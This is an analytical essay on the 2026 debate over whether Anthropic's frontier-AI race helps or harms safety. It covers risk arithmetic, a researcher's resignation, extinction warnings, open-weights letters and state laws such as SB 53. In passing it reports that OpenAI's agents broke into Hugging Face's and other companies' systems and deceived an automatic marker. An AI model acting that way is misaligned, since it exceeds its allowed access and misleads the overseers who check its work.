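Whether that downside is acceptable depends on how much a careful firm's influence lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much its presence raises the risk by making everyone hurry. Nobody knows either number. In an invented example, the risk is 20% if less careful firms lead. A careful firm's influence takes 5 percentage points off, but the added hurry puts some back.

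| | It adds a little competition | It adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if less careful firms lead | 20% | 20% |
| Effect of the careful firm's influence | −5 points | −5 points |
| Effect of the added competition | +2 points | +7 points |
| Risk with the careful firm | 17% | 22% |

In the first case, the firm is building something with a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe, yet the world is still safer because the firm exists. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by three percentage points is equivalent to saving 240 million lives. In the second case, the same firm, with the same good intentions, does harm equivalent to 160 million deaths.

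Amodei can point to some evidence of Anthropic's influence. After the company promised to let outside evaluators work inside it, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But each strong model that Anthropic sells also gives OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry. Nobody has measured either effect, and managers who think of their company as careful will be tempted to overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

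The example also assumes that others will build the technology whatever the careful firm does. Suppose instead that its refusal had a one in four chance of leading to a worldwide halt, which would cut the risk to 1%. The risk if it stayed out would be 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 15%, lower than the 17% risk if it took part. With these figures, staying out is better if the chance of a halt is above about one in six. If the chance is only one in twenty, the risk from staying out is about 19%, and the firm should build.

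Two people who are equally afraid of AI can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should exist. A sceptic who puts all these figures close to zero sees almost no safety benefit in the company and is likely to conclude that it exists to make money.

### Safety researchers who reject the bet

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears about extinction. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going. SURA is Scott Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop, and their employees should resign, even if everyone else carries on.

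Alexander opposes that view, but in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone to racing. His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He doubts that the worldwide pause will happen, and wants careful companies to be in the lead if it doesn't. In Buterin's summary of the fallback plan, those companies would widen their lead now and stop together just before AI became really dangerous. They would then use the lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before their rivals caught up.

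Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for the worldwide pause to fail, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help even the fallback plan.

Buterin objects that anyone can reason this way. He compares the plan with an openly nationalist call for America to race ahead, and says both amount to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". The earlier figures show how this reasoning can increase the risk. Suppose three firms join the race, each believing it is the careful one and expecting to lower the risk from 20% to 17%. If only one of them is right, the risk becomes 20 − 5 + 3 × 2, or 21%, which is higher than if none had joined.

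The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the bet whatever the figures are. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. In November Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of Claude remained before people lost control, the waits would add up to 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

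Many people would share the moral intuition behind this objection. If a stranger is about to expose your family to a 20% risk of death, that doesn't obviously entitle someone else to expose them to a 17% risk instead without asking. Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to take part won't protect the family.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a compromise in which one company stops its research on making models more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals didn't follow, it would resume the research. The company would lose some of its lead, but everyone would learn something about whether the race is inevitable, which is now mostly a matter of opinion.

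### The resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, who had been helping to carry out this bet, attacked it when he resigned on September 8, 2026. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

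Amodei insists in his November essay that the Race to the Top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but Coxon's description suggests that at least some of his colleagues understood it that way.

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse either of faking it, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company in a race would "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on.

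Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted the rest of his post, where he said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. The two statements are compatible, because safe AI may be possible even if nobody is on course to achieve it in time.

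Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also supported Coxon, writing in a personal capacity. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

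Amodei published the first of his two essays four days after the resignation. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the developer paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. But Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting it. *I Agree With Jacob* concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the danger, only about "who gets to hold the wheel".

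### Marketing, blunder, alarm or recklessness

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either calculated "fear marketing" or a terrible communications blunder.

Coxon's finances count against the marketing theory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their promised shares, and that Coxon left after about four, roughly two months too early to own any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

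He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was planning a listing of its own, so he had some interest in persuading investors that AI is powerful. But he had just told more than 100 million people that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly and had suggested a ban on improving its main product, which seems unlikely to raise the share price. Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an article quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. He had evidently arranged some publicity, but most people who sincerely wanted others to hear a warning would do the same.

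None of this shows that Hubinger and Marks were disinterested, since they still worked at Anthropic and may have owned shares in it. Their posts make poor advertising, though. A company might gain by hinting that its product is dangerously powerful, but it is much harder to see how it would gain by admitting that it has no plan for controlling later systems.

The warning also put the share sale at some risk. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the sale must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). Fortune (2026) had described Sacks a few weeks earlier as "no fan of Anthropic", so he was not a neutral judge. The sale went ahead at $83 a share.

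The better evidence for the marketing theory came later, when Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). One morning's trading can't show much about motives, but investors apparently didn't expect the wait to be expensive, so the wait is weak evidence of the company's honesty.

Hubinger's warning could have been both a blunder and sincere, because a gaffe is often something the speaker believes but wasn't supposed to say. Anthropic's official response was much blander than his. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and was building models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. But Amodei largely agreed with the warning, when he could have distanced himself from it if Hubinger had merely misspoken. Axios' reporters had also talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and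 OpenAI over several months, and found them "increasingly spooked".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation between companies and engagement with government could reduce the harm. The Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, so Michael had other reasons to doubt the company's judgement. Gary Marcus, who had no such dispute with Anthropic, told Business Insider that he took AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill everyone.

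Cal Newport accepted that the researchers were sincere, which made him angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that employees of an American company were claiming to be building "a weapon of mass destruction" and had no interest in stopping. He is sceptical about superintelligence and thinks the real danger comes from a narrow kind of agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their income.

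Newport therefore blamed ideology more than greed. He thinks the companies' leaders see superintelligence as a kind of god that will either save the world or destroy it. He wrote the next day that talking to sources connected to the companies had strengthened this view. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory, because it implies that the companies are ignoring their commercial interests, which the marketing theory treats as nearly all they care about.

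His account explains why employees would admit to having no plan, but he is probably wrong about the money. Many customers will pay for an agent that can work unsupervised for days, and the same improvements help an agent break into other companies' computers, even though customers don't need it to. It is also unclear whether belief in superintelligence makes people careless. It may have done so at OpenAI in July, but it also led Coxon to resign.

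### Sincere people can be wrong

There is good evidence that these researchers meant what they wrote, but their sincerity is not evidence that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been entirely sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

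Marks's remark about senior staff has two possible explanations. Senior people see unreleased models and confidential test results, so they may be more worried because they know more. But many of Anthropic's earliest employees joined because they were already worried about AI, and people who join a company early tend to become senior. Even the best inside knowledge is mostly about what current models can do, and it can't show what a superintelligence would want.

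The size of a warning's audience isn't evidence that it is true either. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that the public had become more receptive in the meantime, partly because of anger about data centres and electricity bills. It also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

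### What people hear in "10%"

Much of the shock came from the number. Outside AI, people usually encounter a figure like 10% as a failure rate, which engineers calculate by counting failures. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if one in ten crashed, there would be about 10,000 crashes daily. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

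Hubinger had no past failures from which to calculate a failure rate. AI researchers who estimate a 10% risk of disaster are often deeply uncertain. For example, a researcher might see a 20% chance that alignment is extremely difficult, with a 50% chance of disaster if it is and almost no risk if alignment turns out to be manageable. The overall estimate is 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, but the researcher expects better evidence to move it towards either 50% or zero.

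Hubinger's estimate also differs from a failure rate, which describes a machine that already exists. His estimate covers the next ten years, including whatever companies and governments do in that time, so it could fall if they act on the warning. Amodei makes this point when he objects to the comparison with dice. Someone who works on the problem can see a 10% risk as a reason to keep working on it.

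The public's reaction still made sense. Like the engineer with the doubtful bridge, passengers would sensibly stay off such a plane until somebody knew more. Spread evenly over a decade, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, slightly more than the average American's current chance of dying in a given year from any cause. People who hear a 10% estimate from a company's own head of alignment science can reasonably ask why the company is still building the technology, even if they know that nobody measured the number.

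Hubinger could have prevented some of the confusion by stating what his estimate assumed, such as when superintelligence would arrive and whether governments would step in. He could also have said how far the risk would fall if Anthropic stopped, the figure the company's whole argument depends on.

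## Slowing down, regulation and open models

Anthropic argues that stopping on its own would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. If so, people who want AI to slow down need a law or agreement that binds every developer. They have proposed several since 2023, and many programmers have seen these proposals as threats to open research or favours to the largest companies.

### The pause letter and SB 1047

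The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. None of those companies paused. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against the letter in a joint online broadcast, where LeCun was willing to regulate products but saw no point in regulating research.

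California's SB 1047 followed in 2024. As first written, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to determine before release that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

People who worked with open models pointed out that a company that has published a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies, or stop anyone from retraining the model to do harm. If the law held the company responsible for those copies, its lawyers would advise it not to publish. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, changed the text so that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model would become responsible for the result.

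The amended bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it didn't threaten hobbyists or universities directly. But it could still have hurt them, because they relied on companies such as Meta to train large models and give them away. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law focused on the most advanced models "could give the public a false sense of security".

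### Two letters in July 2026

The argument resumed in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published a letter on July 24 opposing restrictions, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

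The letter argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them gives too much power to a few companies. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers, keep its data there and change supplier, and researchers can look inside the model for faults. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, as a normal technique.

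Four days later, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by August 2, when the programmer Simon Willison compared the two letters in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The employees wanted tools for slowing automated AI research later, if necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

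OpenAI supported both letters, which is consistent, because one is about access to models and the other is about the speed of future development. The two goals could still conflict, because a slowdown that covers only a few large companies won't last long if anyone can download a model good enough to automate AI research.

Some critics treated the second letter as a call for a pause anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents started by ignoring the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. But the critics had some reason to be suspicious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make readers think of today's hacking incidents, while many signatories had in mind machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agreed that the phrase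 was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

Other signatories shared the critics' worries. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in too few hands. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one made in a panic. Even at Anthropic, where nearly half the first-day signatories worked, only about a tenth of the staff signed that day.

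Safety researchers can also misread the open-weights letter as indifference to danger. It says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that month, and Hugging Face still signed the letter.

### Anthropic's position on open weights

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people concluded that it wanted to ban open models. Dario Amodei replied in a company statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

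Amodei wants three other measures. The first is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, because his main fear is an authoritarian government having the world's best AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. The second is action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. The third is compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, and that China would have to agree.

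The same test could still be much harder for an open model to pass. Suppose an open model and a closed one have identical abilities, including knowledge that would help someone make a dangerous virus. The closed model's developer can add filters and monitor its users. Anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards, so testers would have to judge it without them, and it might fail a test that the closed model passes. The difference in risk would be real, but a programmer who expects this result will reasonably see compulsory testing as a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and says that testing should determine whether they have.

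### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, often in ways that put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

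The record of three state bills does not fit Sacks's view well. If he is right, we would expect large AI companies to support these laws, and the laws to burden small companies most.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz or groups it backs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Cautiously in favour after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported | Opposed, then welcomed the signed law | Critical | Signed |
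| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the final version | Supported the final version | Opposed | Signed after changes |

KQED reported that Anthropic at first refused to support SB 1047 unless its rules were made less burdensome. After the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Such weak support would be strange if Anthropic were using the law to crush its competitors, as some claim.

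SB 53 was much narrower. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow those plans and report serious incidents. GovTech described Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies.

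Some opponents complained that the bill regulated small developers too lightly. In letters quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that a small company could also build a dangerous model, and cited China's DeepSeek. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, praised the provisions for start-ups but said the law still risked squeezing them out and "entrenching the biggest players".

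Suppose complying with the law costs $5 million a year. A start-up below the revenue threshold would avoid most of that cost. For a company just above the threshold, $5 million is 1% of revenue, while for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, it is less than 0.01%. The law could therefore put a medium-sized challenger at a slight disadvantage, but it would have little effect on the start-ups Sacks was defending.

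In New York, the strongest resistance came from investors. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Leading the Future, a political fund, spent millions against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. The fund's backers included Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the act. OpenAI itself eventually supported the final version of the act, so even one company's position can be hard to describe.

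The open-weights letter is further evidence against a simple version of the theory. When it appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. They gave up little by signing, but a company quietly hoping for a crackdown would have had no reason to sign.

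Sacks has a better case on Anthropic's other proposals. The limits it proposes on distillation would protect it from cheaper competitors trained on Claude's answers. It has also proposed a federal regulator that would screen advanced models before release. In August 2026 Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval while Chinese companies carried on without such delays.

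Amodei replied that he tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026) sided with him in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But a restaurant doesn't need a new licence for every dish, and AI companies release new models several times a year. A slow regulator could do real damage, and a large company could withstand the delay more easily than a small one.

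Concern for safety and the pursuit of profit would both lead Anthropic to support these proposals, just as both would lead it to limit Fable 5, so its support is weak evidence about its motives. The signatories of the open-weights letter also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the others build products on AI models and would prefer not to pay Anthropic for them.

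### A release that nobody can reverse

Safety researchers worry about open weights mainly because a developer can't take them back once they're released. When the government ordered Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone the same evening, which no company could do with a model already on thousands of private computers.

The open-weights letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Programmers usually treat bugs this way, and it can work for a closed model because the company can withdraw the model once someone demonstrates a harm. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so by then it may be too late. Many safety researchers therefore think it is reckless to wait for proof.

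Suppose a model helps criminals do 10 units of harm a month, and its developer finds out after three months. If the model is closed, the developer withdraws it and the total harm is 30 units. If it is open, the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so the harm continues and the total reaches 600 units after five years.

The usual reply is that somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. If a rival does so seven months after the first release, withdrawing the closed model prevents harm only from the fourth month through the seventh. Total harm after five years is then 560 units, so keeping the first model closed prevents 40 units of harm instead of 570. Both sides accept that the gap is short. Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, and Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within "a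 few months" of American ones.

Supporters of open models conclude that defenders should prepare for dangerous abilities to spread and that they need the same abilities themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but noted that restricting access wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers and might favour large AI companies. Amodei instead concludes from the same short gap that tests and chip controls have to apply to rivals too. Which response makes sense in the example depends on whether anything can stop the second release.

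The reply about defence works better for software than for biology. A developer can fix a flaw in a program in days and send the fix to every user, although many open-source projects are much slower. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments would take years to reach everyone. He thinks the letter's assumption that defenders will benefit more is unjustified. He doesn't claim to know that attackers would have the advantage, but he thinks testers should find out which side would benefit more before a release.

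Open models also help safety research, because people outside a company can study how a model works internally only if its weights are available. Much academic safety research depends on this kind of study, and two of the signatories, the research group EleutherAI and the company Goodfire, specialise in it. Anthropic's secret limits on Fable 5's help with AI research gave scientists another reason to want models that no company could alter without their knowledge.

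Governments have similar worries. Kahn cited a Financial Times report that Britain was studying what would happen if it lost access to American frontier models, partly because of the Fable 5 shutdown. Being able to withdraw a dangerous model protects the public, but it also gives one company or government power over everyone who relies on the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

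### What people with different priors can support

In the earlier calculation, someone who put the risk of disaster at 0.1% expected a precaution to bring 0.1 units of benefit, and was right to reject it because its burden was 1 unit. The same person should accept a precaution with a burden of 0.05 units, and might accept a more burdensome one if it also prevented ordinary fraud or hacking. Sceptics and safety researchers are therefore most likely to agree on measures that impose little burden or serve several purposes.

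SB 53 came close to this. The state senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The committee's list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project, but also labour unions, a parents' television council, a local privacy group and the University of California. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to AINews. He later joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

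Incident reporting is the easiest measure for a software engineer to accept, because good engineering teams already write up their failures for others to learn from. Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. But late amendments to SB 53 narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July without hurting anybody, so SB 53 might not have required a report unless the agents' deception of the automatic marker counted. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, and a similar rule for AI would produce evidence that both sides could use.

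Whistleblower protection should also appeal both to people who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI and to people who think they hide them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report violations. The ban covers both exaggeration and concealment, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who knew that a company had invented a threat to impress investors could therefore be protected for reporting it. But only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents qualify. Outside testers don't, and someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not either.

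Both sides support independent testing, but they disagree about what should happen to a model that fails. The open-weights letter favours "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and Amodei wants tests before release. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time, proposed a standards body to run the tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Sacks would object to a body that could hold up a release. Requiring companies to let outsiders test a model and publish what they find would avoid that dispute, and would give sceptics better evidence than the company's own claims. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it.

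The least controversial measure is software hardening, finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it as part of resilience, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the same purpose. Open-source projects had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so paying more people to fix flaws would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero.

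Agreement on state laws came partly from weakening them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got the RAISE Act rewritten to follow SB 53 closely. The original would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. At its August rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Rules this light are poor evidence of regulatory capture, but they may not change much at a company determined to ignore them.

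Slowing down remains much more divisive. In September 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on frontier companies to agree immediately on a way to pace AI development that outsiders could verify. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had already warned that competition law could hinder such an agreement, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Independent checks would reassure a safety researcher that no company was cheating, but a sceptic who sees the agreement as a cartel would consider it more harmful if every company kept to it.
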